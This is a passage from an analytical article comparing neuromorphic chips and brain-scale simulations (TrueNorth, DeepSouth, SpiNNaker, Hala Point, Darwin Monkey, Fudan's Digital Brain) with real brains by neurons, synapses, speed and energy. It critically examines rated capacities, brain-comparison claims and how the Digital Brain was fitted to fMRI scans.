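The 48-chip system has 48 million neurons, more than twice as many as a mouse's cortex but fewer than the roughly 70 million in a mouse's whole brain. It falls much further short on synapses. It has about 13 billion, including those that are off, while the lowest estimate for the mouse cortex alone is 20 billion. IBM's 2006 simulation of part of a mouse cortex had almost four times as many synapses as this hardware.

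### LeCun's criticism and what the chip could do

In TrueNorth's first public test, Merolla and colleagues used it to detect people, cyclists, cars and trucks in video of street scenes, at 400 by 240 pixels and 30 frames per second. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of the neural networks used to recognise images, wrote to journalists that the chip seemed very limited and that the task "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He doubted that IBM's approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors.

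Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, replied that TrueNorth was "like the first transistor" and would need many generations before it could compete. He thereby conceded LeCun's point about the 2014 chip, but he thought the approach would eventually bring such computing to mobile phones and that graphics processors never would. The blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) recounts that LeCun repeated his objection at MIT that year, saying that spiking chips had not beaten any existing benchmark on the field's standard data sets.

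Esser and colleagues took up that challenge a year later with eight standard tests of image and sound recognition, which included everyday objects, house numbers, German traffic signs, company logos and the sounds of speech. The networks came close to the best published accuracy, and the chip classified between 1,200 and 2,600 inputs per second while using 25 to 275 milliwatts. The group simulated the largest networks, which needed several chips.

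These results addressed much of LeCun's complaint about testing, but they relied on convolutional networks, which he had helped to develop. The group trained the networks on ordinary graphics processors and then copied the weights to the chip. Each weight could be only −1, 0 or 1 and took two of the chip's synapses to represent, which limited each neuron to 128 inputs and each chip to 134 million weights.

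The networks also didn't use the timing of spikes. Esser and colleagues set each neuron to start every image at zero, add up its inputs in one tick, and either fire or not. TrueNorth's best results therefore came from using its spiking neurons as simple on-off switches in a conventional image classifier.

Efficiency fell when several chips were combined. A single chip could classify more than 6,000 images per joule. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), a later review, gives 360 to 1,420 per joule for boards with several chips.

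IBM's next major design in this line, NorthPole, appeared in 2023. It places memory and computing together on the chip and uses no external memory (Defense One, 2023), as TrueNorth did. But NorthPole has no spiking neurons and runs conventional neural networks with low-precision numbers. IBM had kept the brain-inspired layout, which saved energy, and dropped spiking, which TrueNorth's most successful applications had hardly used. This supports LeCun's doubts about spiking, but not his broader doubt that a chip with a brain-inspired layout could compete.

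### DeepSouth and the matching of rates

In December 2023, André van Schaik of Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, a machine for simulating networks of spiking neurons. The university's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* gives its speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations per second (SOPS), "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain". This claim compares the machine with a brain only by rate of operations, and doesn't depend on how many neurons it simulates, in how much biological detail, or what behaviour they produce.

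The university did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the brain's rate. The obvious method is to multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per second, but neither is known precisely.

| Synapses in the brain | Spikes per neuron per second | Synaptic operations per second | DeepSouth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 | 1 × 10^14 | 228% |
| 1.8 × 10^14 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 127% |
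| 3.2 × 10^14 | 1 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 71% |
| 3.2 × 10^14 | 4.4 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 16% |
| 10^15 | 10 | 1 × 10^16 | 2% |

The middle rows use the better-supported synapse counts, and 4.4 spikes per second is the firing rate in the K computer's network. The university's claim is reasonable if neurons average one spike per second, but with other values in common use, the machine would reach a few percent of a brain's rate.

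Even if two networks' rates match exactly, the networks may differ in size, because a small network whose neurons fire often can perform as many synaptic operations per second as a large one whose neurons fire rarely. At 58 billion SOPS per chip, fewer than 4,000 TrueNorth chips would equal DeepSouth's 228 trillion. In 2014, IBM planned a rack with about that many chips, which would have had a trillion synapses, or about half a percent of the number in a human brain.

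Journalists added confusion by mixing units. The Debrief's *World's first supercomputer that will rival the human brain* gives DeepSouth's speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations per second and the human brain's as a billion billion mathematical operations per second, or an exaflop. A reader who treats the two kinds of operation as the same would conclude, contrary to the headline, that DeepSouth reaches 0.02% of a brain's speed.

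DeepSouth was due to start by April 2024. It uses off-the-shelf FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire, according to The Decoder's *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024*. But Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* noted that little information about the hardware was available. The university does not seem to have published a human-size simulation on the machine since then, so the 228 trillion synaptic operations per second is still a design figure.

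### Comparisons with a 20-watt brain

To show how wasteful ordinary computers are, IBM compared them with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Modha calculated that a computer able to run the Sequoia network in real time would need 12 gigawatts, 600 million times as much as a brain. He apparently multiplied Sequoia's power, around 8 megawatts, by the slowdown factor of about 1,500.

But the Sequoia run simulated TrueNorth cores, and real TrueNorth chips could run the same network on far less power. It would take about 509,000 chips, which would draw 36 kilowatts at 70 milliwatts each. Boards and connections add a lot to this. Modha expected the rack with 4,096 chips to draw about 4 kilowatts in total, or nearly 1 watt per chip. At that rate, the whole network would need half a megawatt, still 24,000 times less than his figure of 12 gigawatts. Most of the gap between Sequoia and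 the brain therefore came from simulating the chips on a machine built for other work.

IEEE Spectrum wrote that TrueNorth came "tantalizingly close" to the brain's efficiency, based on the chip's power density of 20 milliwatts per square centimetre. Power density indicates how hot a surface gets, and a chip can have a low value because it has fewer working parts in the same area. IBM's figures imply a chip area of about 3.5 square centimetres, so each square centimetre has about 300,000 neurons and 77 million synapses. The same area of cortex has 10 million neurons and 100 billion synapses, according to the standard square-millimetre model.

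Energy per synaptic operation is a better measure, though still a rough one. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of one spike per second, a brain uses about 0.06 to 0.11 picojoules per operation. TrueNorth's 46 billion SOPS per watt comes to 22 picojoules, which is 200 to 350 times as much. The brain's figure also includes the energy its cells need to stay alive. A real synapse does more than add a whole number to a total, since it has its own time course and can change with experience.

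## SpiNNaker and the gap between rated capacity and networks run

Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker (Spiking Neural Network Architecture) to be more flexible than TrueNorth. Its model neurons are programs running on a million small general-purpose processors, so researchers can change the neurons' equations. The university switched on the finished machine, partly funded by the Human Brain Project, in November 2018. It aimed to simulate a billion neurons, which the university compared to 1% of a human brain. The most realistic large network the machine had run by then had 77,169 neurons.

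### Small cores and tiny packets

Each SpiNNaker chip has 18 simple, low-power ARM processor cores running at 200 megahertz. *sPyNNaker* (Rhodes, Bogdan and colleagues, 2018) describes how the machine's software uses them. Each core has 96 kilobytes of its own memory and shares 128 megabytes with the chip's other cores. The cores have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so the programs use fixed-point arithmetic. A board holds 48 chips, and the full machine has 1,200 boards, according to New Electronics' *Thinking machines*. That makes 57,600 chips and just over a million cores.

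When a model neuron fires, its core sends out a 40-bit packet, with 8 bits for control and 32 to identify the neuron. The packet doesn't list its targets, so a router on each chip looks up the neuron's number in a table and copies the packet to any of six neighbouring chips, and to any cores on its own chip that need it. One packet can branch to thousands of destinations, much as a nerve fibre does.

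When a core receives a packet, it copies the sending neuron's list of synapses from the chip's shared memory and then delivers the spike in the usual way. Each synapse takes up four bytes, compared with 16 or 24 in the K computer's simulation.

Every core also has a timer, normally set to one millisecond, and updates its neurons each time the timer goes off. Unlike the processors in a supercomputer simulation, it doesn't wait for the others to finish. This keeps the network running in real time, which is useful for controlling a robot. But a core that receives more spikes than it can handle in a millisecond has to drop some of them, unless the user slows the simulation down.

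### A million cores times a thousand neurons

The designers started from the network they wanted to run, with a billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and an average of 10 spikes per second:

10^9 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10^13 synaptic operations per second

The SpiNNaker group assumed that each of these operations would take 20 processor instructions, for a total of 2 × 10^14 instructions per second. A 200-megahertz core can perform about 2 × 10^8 instructions per second, so the machine needed a million cores, each simulating a thousand neurons. The billion neurons were therefore a design target that the group used to decide how many cores to build.

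Later descriptions started instead from the capacity of each core. A project description on ModelDB, an online collection of neural models, multiplies a million cores by a thousand neurons per core to get a billion neurons, just over 1% of the human brain's 85 billion. *Structural Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Many-Core Neuromorphic System* qualifies the per-core figure, describing each core as "theoretically capable" of simulating a thousand neurons with a thousand inputs each.

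In 2013, five years before the million-core machine was finished, Painkras, Plana and colleagues wrote in *SpiNNaker*, a paper on the chip, that the system "can model" up to a billion neurons in real time. The University of Manchester's 2018 announcement, *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time*, was more cautious and said the creators "eventually aim" to reach a billion. New Electronics then reported that the machine could simulate roughly 1% of the human brain.

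The 1% refers to neurons alone. The machine was designed for a trillion synapses, which is 0.1% of the quadrillion the university gave for the human brain. With the better-supported counts of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, the share is 0.3 to 0.6%.

The announcement also credited SpiNNaker with more than "200 million million actions per second", which matches the 2 × 10^14 processor instructions per second in the design. DeepSouth's similar figure of 228 trillion per second counts synaptic operations instead. At 20 instructions per synaptic operation, SpiNNaker's total would be only 10 trillion synaptic operations per second.

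### A square millimetre of cortex on six boards

The square-millimetre cortex model, which has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, is the best test of what SpiNNaker can do. A smaller network can't have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that two neurons are connected. Since the model already includes about half of each neuron's inputs, larger models need only moderately more synapses per neuron. A machine that can run this model should therefore be able to run bigger ones with more boards.

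*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) compares runs of the model on both systems by how often the neurons fired, how irregular the spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. Several of the researchers had helped to develop SpiNNaker or NEST. The two systems' results differed about as much as those of two NEST runs with different random numbers. Because SpiNNaker uses simpler arithmetic, it stored some synaptic strengths about 2% too low, but this did not visibly harm the results.

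SpiNNaker's specialised hardware had no advantage in speed or energy over NEST running on an ordinary computing cluster. SpiNNaker was designed to run in real time, but the simulation, which took six boards and 1,934 cores, ran 20 times slower. NEST got down to about three times slower than real time. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic operation, and NEST used 5.8 at its most efficient setting, where it ran 4.6 times slower than real time.

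Generating the network's connections took around an hour, down from more than eight before the group sped it up. Simulating 10 seconds of biological time then took 200 seconds.

At the rated thousand neurons per core, the model would have fit on 78 cores. It used 25 times as many and ran 20 times slower than real time, so each core delivered about one five-hundredth of its rated capacity.

### Why realistic synapses leave room for fewer neurons

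A core can process only so many synaptic operations per second, and SpiNNaker's designers planned for 10 million. Dividing this by the number of operations each neuron needs gives the number of neurons a core can carry:

neurons per core = 10^7 / (synapses per neuron × spikes per second)

A core can simulate 1,000 neurons if each has 1,000 synapses and fires 10 times per second. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, a common estimate for cortex, it can simulate 100. A million cores could then simulate 100 million neurons, about the number the university gives for a mouse's brain. Each core could simulate more neurons at a lower firing rate, but memory also sets a limit. The whole machine has about 7.4 terabytes of shared memory, which can hold 1.8 trillion four-byte synapses. That is more than enough for a billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, but at 10,000 synapses each it can hold only 180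 million neurons.

The cortex model's short time step adds to the problem. SpiNNaker's designers assumed steps of one millisecond, but input currents in the model fade with a time constant of half a millisecond, so it needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Van Albada and colleagues calculated the effect on a core with 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, which has only 20,000 cycles for each of these shorter steps if the model runs in real time.

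| Clock cycles per millisecond of biological time | Neuron updates | Synapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: 1,000 synapses, 1 ms steps | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 synapses, 0.1 ms steps | 200,000 | 180,000 | 380,000 |
| 10,000 synapses, 0.1 ms steps | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | 2,000,000 |

The figure in the last row is ten times what the core can do in real time. Other overheads roughly doubled the slowdown, to the measured factor of 20.

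This account is simplified, because the cores in the actual run had only 80 neurons each instead of the thousand in the design. Reducing the number of neurons per core helped less than one might expect, because a core has to look up each incoming spike and fetch its list of synapses however short the list is. In the cortex model, any two neurons have about a 5% chance of being connected, so a spike reaches about 50 targets on a core with 1,000 neurons but only four on a core with 80. This problem was more extreme on the K computer.

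### Real time in 2019

A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, ran the same model in real time on the same type of chip by dividing the work differently. Previously, each core updated its own neurons and processed all their incoming spikes. In the new version, one core updates 64 neurons while three others handle the spikes sent to them, with one taking spikes from inhibitory neurons and two sharing those from excitatory neurons. The cores pass the results through the chip's shared memory, which greatly reduces the number of packets.

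Each step had to finish within 100 microseconds. Updating 64 neurons took about 67 microseconds, and processing even a spike with a single target took 3.55 microseconds, or about 710 clock cycles. The original design had allowed 20 instructions per synaptic operation, although a spike with many targets spreads the fixed processing time over all of them. A core could process about 26 spikes per step and discarded the rest.

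Discarding spikes kept every step on schedule, but the simulation missed 0.8% of its synaptic operations when random spikes stood in for input from the rest of the brain, and 3% when a constant current did. The network's overall statistics still agreed well with NEST's. A program that must never lose a spike would have to run more slowly or use more cores.

The constant-current version filled 6.6 boards and the random-spike version 8.4, though the software reserved 12 boards for each. Energy use fell to about 0.6 microjoules per synaptic operation. The machine drew about twice as much power as in 2018, but for a twentieth of the time. About three-quarters of the energy went to keeping the 12 boards and their cooling switched on, which would have taken the same energy with no network running.

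Rhodes and colleagues also ran the model for 12 hours, simulating 12 hours of biological time. The K computer, which ran a far larger network 2,400 times slower than real time, would have needed more than three years to simulate the same period. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run the cortex model in real time, but it remained the fastest for less than two years. The table combines the two SpiNNaker studies with results that Senk and colleagues collected.

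| Run of the square-millimetre model | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Microjoules per synaptic operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 |
| NEST, 2018 | 3 cluster nodes | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| GeNN, 2018 | 1 GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 12 boards | 1 | 0.60–0.63 |
| GeNN, 2023 | 1 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| neuroAIx, 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |

By 2023 a single gaming graphics card ran the model almost four times faster than real time, using about an eighth of SpiNNaker's energy. SpiNNaker is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its chips are made with a much older process, with 130-nanometre features against the graphics card's 5. Senk and colleagues calculate that SpiNNaker's design would beat the conventional processors if it were built with equally modern technology. That is an extrapolation, but the 2019 result supports it, because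 SpiNNaker roughly matched the GPUs of its day despite the older process.

### How much of the machine has a network filled?

In 2018, van Albada and colleagues described their simulation as the largest yet on SpiNNaker. It had 300 million synapses, and the previous maximum was 86 million. An earlier test had more neurons, up to 250,000 on a single board, but they were simpler to simulate, with one-millisecond steps and far fewer synapses per neuron. That test used about 20 nanojoules per synaptic operation. The realistic model from the van Albada simulation used about 300 times as much energy per operation in 2018 and 30 times as much in 2019.

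The next larger standard test is the macaque model of 4.13 million neurons that Knight and Nowotny ran on a single GPU. Senk and colleagues list three programs that could run it by 2025, all on conventional processors or GPUs, and do not mention SpiNNaker. The largest documented run on SpiNNaker therefore still seems to be the square-millimetre model, which fits on less than 1% of the machine's boards.

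If the entire machine simulated as many neurons per board as it did in 2019, it could run 11 to 14 million in real time. That is about as many as in a mouse's cortex, and 0.01% to 0.02% of the number in a human brain. Better software could raise the figure. Van Albada and colleagues expected that the cortex model, which needed at least 4,840 cores in 2019, would eventually fit on about 320, or half a board. The full machine could then hold about 240 million neurons.

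Even these estimates depend on the machine working as well at full size as it does on a few boards. Rhodes and colleagues argue that it should, because their model already spans several boards and the routers spread the traffic. But each router adds about half a microsecond to a packet's journey. If the 57,600 chips form a square grid, some packets must cross at least 120 of them, which would take more than half of a 100-microsecond step. With sparse long-distance connections, more spikes would also arrive at cores where they have no targets.

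The university's announcement mentioned what the machine had run, including an "80,000 neuron model of a segment of the cortex", a model of the basal ganglia (a region that Parkinson's disease affects), and the control system of a small robot. The cortex model has about 1/12,500 of the billion neurons mentioned in the same announcement.

### What SpiNNaker2 adds

Researchers in Dresden and Manchester jointly developed SpiNNaker2, which uses a 22-nanometre process and has 152 cores per chip. Each core has 128 kilobytes of memory, floating-point hardware, and special circuits for exponentials and for the matrix multiplications common in AI. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and handle more than 1.8 billion synaptic operations per second, with one-millisecond steps. The chip draws less than a quarter of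 a watt when idle.

These figures still come to about a thousand neurons and 12 million synaptic operations per second per core, close to the targets for the original machine. Most of the gain comes from fitting more than eight times as many cores on each chip. The square-millimetre model needs about 960 million synaptic operations per second, so a single SpiNNaker2 chip has more than enough rated capacity to run it. But the first SpiNNaker's rated capacity also seemed more than adequate, and the model's shorter time steps would again add a lot of work. Senk and colleagues expected SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times better in density and energy efficiency, but their list of completed runs includes none on the new chip.

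*SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a large version with five million cores, or about 33,000 chips. At 150,000 neurons per chip, that gives five billion neurons, or 6% of a human brain. The billion-neuron figure for the original SpiNNaker came from the same kind of calculation, which has the same weaknesses here.

SpiNNaker2 also has a different purpose. Furber's group built the first machine mainly for neuroscience and robotics. He told New Electronics that nobody knows "how much detail you can strip away" from a brain before losing something important, and programmable cores let researchers test different answers. Scholze and colleagues start from the growing energy use of AI and present SpiNNaker2 as a platform for combining spiking networks with conventional ones.

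### An owl and a macaque

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine with a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons. Zhejiang University in China followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has a capacity of more than two billion. Each total is the maximum number of neurons per core or chip multiplied by the number of cores or chips. Hala Point uses Loihi 2 chips with 140,544 cores in total. *Darwin3* (2023), a paper on the chip used in Darwin Monkey, lists a maximum of about 8,000 neurons per core for Loihi 2. Darwin Monkey has 960 chips that support up to 2.35 million neurons each, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

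| | SpiNNaker | Hala Point | Darwin Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated neurons | 1 billion | 1.15 billion | over 2 billion |
| Rated synapses | 1 trillion | 128 billion | over 100 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 111 | about 50 |
| Power | about 72 kW (estimate) | 2.6 kW at most | about 2 kW |
| Largest documented brain model | 77,169 neurons, 300 million synapses | fruit fly brain, about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, on the same type of chip | zebrafish and mouse models, sizes not reported |
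| Demonstrated tasks | real-time cortex model, robot control | fly brain simulation | reasoning, text generation and mathematics with a DeepSeek model |

The estimate for SpiNNaker leaves out cooling and assumes one watt per chip plus another 12 watts per board, the figures that van Albada and colleagues use.

Intel compared Hala Point's neuron capacity with that of an owl's brain, which may well be fair for neurons alone. But Hala Point has 111 synapses per neuron, less than a third of the average in the fruit fly's wiring map and well below even the low estimate of 2,160 for mammalian cortex. Darwin Monkey has only about 50. It has as many neurons as a macaque's cortex, two billion, but its 100 billion synapses are only 0.3 to 5% of the macaque's. Both machines have about as many synapses as a mouse's cortex, and IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009 had roughly 70 to 90 times as many as either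 machine.

A user who needs 2,160 to 10,000 synapses per neuron can't also use Darwin Monkey's full rated number of neurons, because the machine would have enough synapses for only 10 to 46 million. Researchers have already met the same problem on BrainScaleS, a German machine. Senk and colleagues report that one of its silicon wafers has 196,000 neuron circuits, more than twice as many as the square-millimetre model needs, but only 43 million synapses. The model didn't fit, so researchers had to run a reduced version, joining several circuits together to give each neuron enough inputs.

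Hala Point's speed can also mislead when compared with a human brain's. eeNews Europe's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system* reports that it can run its full capacity 20 times faster than a human brain, a slowdown factor of 0.05. But that network has a little over 1% of a human brain's neurons and less than 0.1% of its synapses. The article also gives a rate of more than 380 trillion synapses processed per second, well above the rate that DeepSouth's builders compared with the human brain's.

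The documented brain model in the table for Hala Point comes from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). It has about one eight-thousandth of the neurons Hala Point is rated for. But it is a more interesting brain simulation than its size suggests because it follows the wiring map of a real fruit fly, unlike the randomly wired network on SpiNNaker.

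There is less public evidence for Darwin Monkey. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports the developers' claim that the machine can mimic how a monkey's brain works. Its reported achievements in reasoning and mathematics came from an AI model by the company DeepSeek, so they are little evidence of whether it can simulate a macaque's brain. The team has also used it to simulate the brains of zebrafish and mice, and hopes it will be a research tool for neuroscientists and a step towards human-like AI.

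Intel makes no such claim for Hala Point, which it built for research on more efficient AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes the machine's purpose there as large-scale "brain-based computing" for research teams at the laboratory and the US nuclear security agency. According to eeNews Europe, Hala Point is "not intended for neuroscience modeling".

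## Human-size simulations and where their wiring comes from

Neuromorphic machines are still far short of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, but several supercomputer simulations have reached that number. IBM's 2012 simulation on Sequoia passed it using simulated TrueNorth cores, and IBM spread out their connections to strain the computer. Since 2020, groups in Japan and China have built networks of about human size with wiring that roughly follows brain anatomy. In the two largest, much of the wiring comes from brain scans, which show how much tissue there is and where the main fibre bundles run but can't show single neurons or synapses.

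### A human-size cerebellum

About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. In 2020, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki reported simulating a human-size cerebellum on the K computer. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write in *Digital Twin Brain* that the simulation had 68 billion neurons, used 82,944 processors and ran 416 times slower than real time.

A simulation can reach a large neuron count most easily by modeling the cerebellum. At the average of 85 synapses per neuron that Lu and colleagues cite, the model would have about 5.8 trillion synapses, half as many as the random network of 2014. That network had only 1.86 billion neurons and ran six times slower on the same machine.

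The regular structure of the cerebellum also helps. The simulation program, MONET, treats the tissue as layered sheets and divides them into tiles, so neurons close together can share a processor. Igarashi's group had used the same approach in 2019 for a sheet of cortex with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, connected according to the distance between neurons. The sheet had more than twice as many synapses as the random network, but simulating one second of its activity took 322 seconds instead of 2,482 and used fewer of K's processors.

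### Fudan's Digital Brain

Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all the main parts of the brain together. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues) describes the model and appeared as a preprint in 2022 before being published in 2024. The model has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and a reported 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on 14,012 GPUs.

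Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired an average of 7 spikes per second, 79 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 119 seconds at 30. The running time less than doubled even though the firing rate more than quadrupled. A straight line through the first and last figures suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds were spent on work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating the neurons.

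The reported total of 47.8 trillion synapses is twice the number of connections in the model. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex and the nearby deep structures an average of 1,000 inputs, and each neuron in the cerebellum and brainstem 100, which makes 23.9 trillion connections. The total probably counts each connection twice because every connection acts through two types of receptor, one fast and one slow, and has a separate strength for each. The model's reported 49.52 trillion parameters support this explanation, since they equal 47.8 trillion strengths plus 20 values for each of the 86 billion neurons.

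The Digital Brain has 23.9 trillion connections, or 7 to 13% of the synapses in a human brain by the better-supported counts. Wang and Aimone also put it at roughly a tenth, although their own estimate of 10^15 synapses in the human brain would make it less than 5%. Lu and colleagues say that limits on memory and communication kept them from using the 10,000 inputs per neuron often quoted for the human brain. They found that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware, which would mean around 126,000 GPUs.

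It is unclear how the program held even the smaller number. The preprint describes an 18-byte record for each connection, so the whole network would need about 430 terabytes, almost twice the memory on the GPUs. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses, which would explain how the network fit in memory.

### From a brain scan to a network

The brain in the Digital Brain is Jianfeng Feng's own. The group scanned him with several kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and built the network in five steps:

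1. An anatomical scan divides his brain into voxels, cubes 3 millimetres on each side, and measures the grey matter in each. Grey matter is the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. The group used 23,863 voxels and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter.
2. A diffusion scan measures how water moves through the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the likely paths of fibre bundles and count the paths between each pair of voxels. Only 0.72% of the pairs have any.
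3. The program turns these counts into probabilities. The share of voxel A's long-range inputs that come from voxel B is the number of paths between A and B divided by the number of all paths that reach A.
4. The scans can't show the wiring inside a voxel, so the group took it from other sources. Imaging of a protein found at synapses, combined with anatomical data, suggested that about two-sevenths of a cortical neuron's inputs come from its own voxel. A statistical map of a cat's visual cortex determined how the layers connect.
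5. For each neuron, the program draws the individual senders at random from the populations chosen in the earlier steps. It also draws the strength of each connection at random.

Suppose a neuron in voxel A has 1,000 inputs. About 286 come from its own voxel and 714 from elsewhere. If 60% of the paths that reach A come from voxel B, the neuron gets about 428 inputs from B. Only excitatory neurons send long-range connections in this model, and they make up 80% of the 834,000 neurons in an average cortical voxel. The program therefore picks 428 of roughly 670,000 neurons at random, with equal probability. There are more than 10^1500 ways to make that choice for this one neuron, and the scan contains no information that favors one over another.

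The total of 86 billion neurons is also an assumption. The group assigned 19% of them to the cortex, 80% to the cerebellum and 1% to the rest of the brain, and used the scan only to distribute them within each region. If Feng had 70 billion neurons, the model would still have 86 billion.

### What a connectome would add

A connectome, such as the one for the fruit fly, maps which neuron actually connects to which and in what direction. A diffusion scan cannot even show the direction, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because water moves both ways along a fibre.

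The Digital Brain's wiring data have much lower resolution than the fly's. One cortical voxel of the Digital Brain has six times as many neurons as the fly's whole brain. The diffusion scan gives about 4 million non-zero values for pairs of voxels, or at most one value for every 5.8 million connections in the model.

Two networks built from the same scan with different random numbers would have the same averages but almost no individual connections in common. This may not matter much for studying how activity spreads between large regions, since that depends heavily on the fibre bundles. But if people store what they have learned in which particular neurons connect and how strongly, as most neuroscientists presume, a network built this way contains none of Feng's memories or skills. The model also uses the same average circuit, taken from a cat's visual cortex, for the areas of his brain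 that handle speech.

The wiring is still closer to a human brain's than that of most earlier simulations of this size. In a 2023 version of the work, prepared for the Gordon Bell Prize, Lu and colleagues dismissed existing billion-neuron networks as "simple homogeneous and toy in science". "Simple homogeneous" fits the K computer's random network, but its developers had only meant to test software.

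The uneven wiring also made the program harder to run. Some voxels send out up to 35 times as many connections as others, and the whole simulation has to wait for the slowest GPU. The researchers therefore put strongly connected neurons on the same GPU where possible. They also sorted the GPUs into groups and sent messages between groups through a relay.

### How the Digital Brain was fitted to brain scans

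The Fudan group first checked the program's calculations by adding a small test network to the full simulation and running a copy of that network on ordinary processors. The spike times matched to the millisecond. Using a time step of 1 millisecond instead of one a thousand times shorter changed the neurons' voltages by about 5% over one second, and the error grew in longer runs.

For a comparison with a real brain, Lu and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Feng's scanner recorded a frame every 0.8 seconds. The simulation produces spikes, so the group needed a further set of equations to calculate the blood-oxygen signal that the spikes in each voxel would cause. It then adjusted the synapses until this signal followed the measured one, using a method called an ensemble Kalman filter. At each frame the method does the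 following:

1. It runs many copies of the model with slightly different synaptic strengths.
2. It compares the copies' predicted signals with the measured signal.
3. It shifts the strengths in the direction that reduces the error:

new strength = old strength + K · (measured signal − predicted signal)

The program calculates K from the differences between the copies. If copies with 1% stronger synapses give a signal 2 units higher, and the measured signal is 1 unit above the prediction, the filter raises the strength by slightly less than 0.5%, because part of that 1 unit may be noise in the scan.

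With Feng at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the filter had used the same measurements to adjust the model. The group had processed the scans to keep only slow fluctuations, lasting 10 to 100 seconds, so a correction every 0.8 seconds could follow them easily. The simulated signal also lagged behind the real one, and the group shifted it by two frames before calculating the correlation. This shift paired each simulated value with a measurement that the filter had already used.

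The program drew nearly all of the model's 49.52 trillion parameters at random. The filter adjusted only hyperparameters, numbers that describe the distribution from which a whole population of neurons gets its synaptic strengths. Lu and colleagues do not give a total for these, but their description implies at least one for each of the 23,863 voxels, or about 165,000 if each population in a voxel has its own. The method also allows these values to change from frame to frame. The resting scan has 400 frames, or 9.5 million measurements across all voxels. Even with only one hyperparameter per voxel, re-estimating it at every frame gives as many adjustable values as measurements, and a model with that much freedom can follow almost any slow signal.

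The group fitted a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and an average of 100 connections each, then drew the full network's connection strengths from the fitted distributions. This took far less computation than fitting 86 billion neurons directly. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks built this way gave very similar scan signals. Since a network 430 times smaller gives nearly the same result, the fit provides little evidence about the value of having 86 billion neurons.

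A second experiment was a better test. Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant he found each one. The model's input came from his brain signal, not from the pictures. The group used the filter to find input currents that made the simulated primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, follow the signal measured in Feng's. It then let the activity spread through the rest of the model, whose synapses kept their settings from the resting scan.

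| Part of the brain | Average correlation with Feng's scan during the task |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex, fitted directly | over 0.98 |
| Cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Subcortex | 0.37 |
| Brainstem | 0.35 |
| Whole brain | 0.53 |

The lower rows do test the model, because the group had not fitted them to the task. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex matched the scan better, which suggests that the fibre map contains some real information. The published result is weaker than the correlation above 0.65 that Lu and colleagues claimed in 2023.

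The group also used the simulated activity to predict Feng's ratings, with a formula trained on his real brain activity. The predictions correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. This correlation is quite uncertain because there were only 30 pictures. Lu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.688, but the standard formula gives a much wider one, from about 0.27 to 0.77. The signal they fed into the simulated visual cortex came from Feng's response to each picture, so it may already have contained much of the information about his ratings. Predicting the ratings from that signal alone would be a useful control.

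Wang and Aimone, who were not involved, called the study an important computational milestone but thought its experiments could only show the brain "in broad strokes". Lu and colleagues agree that fitting scan signals alone does not establish the model's value for neuroscience. They also say the model leaves out several features of the brain, including learning, many types of receptor, and the delays as spikes travel between regions.

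### CerebroSim

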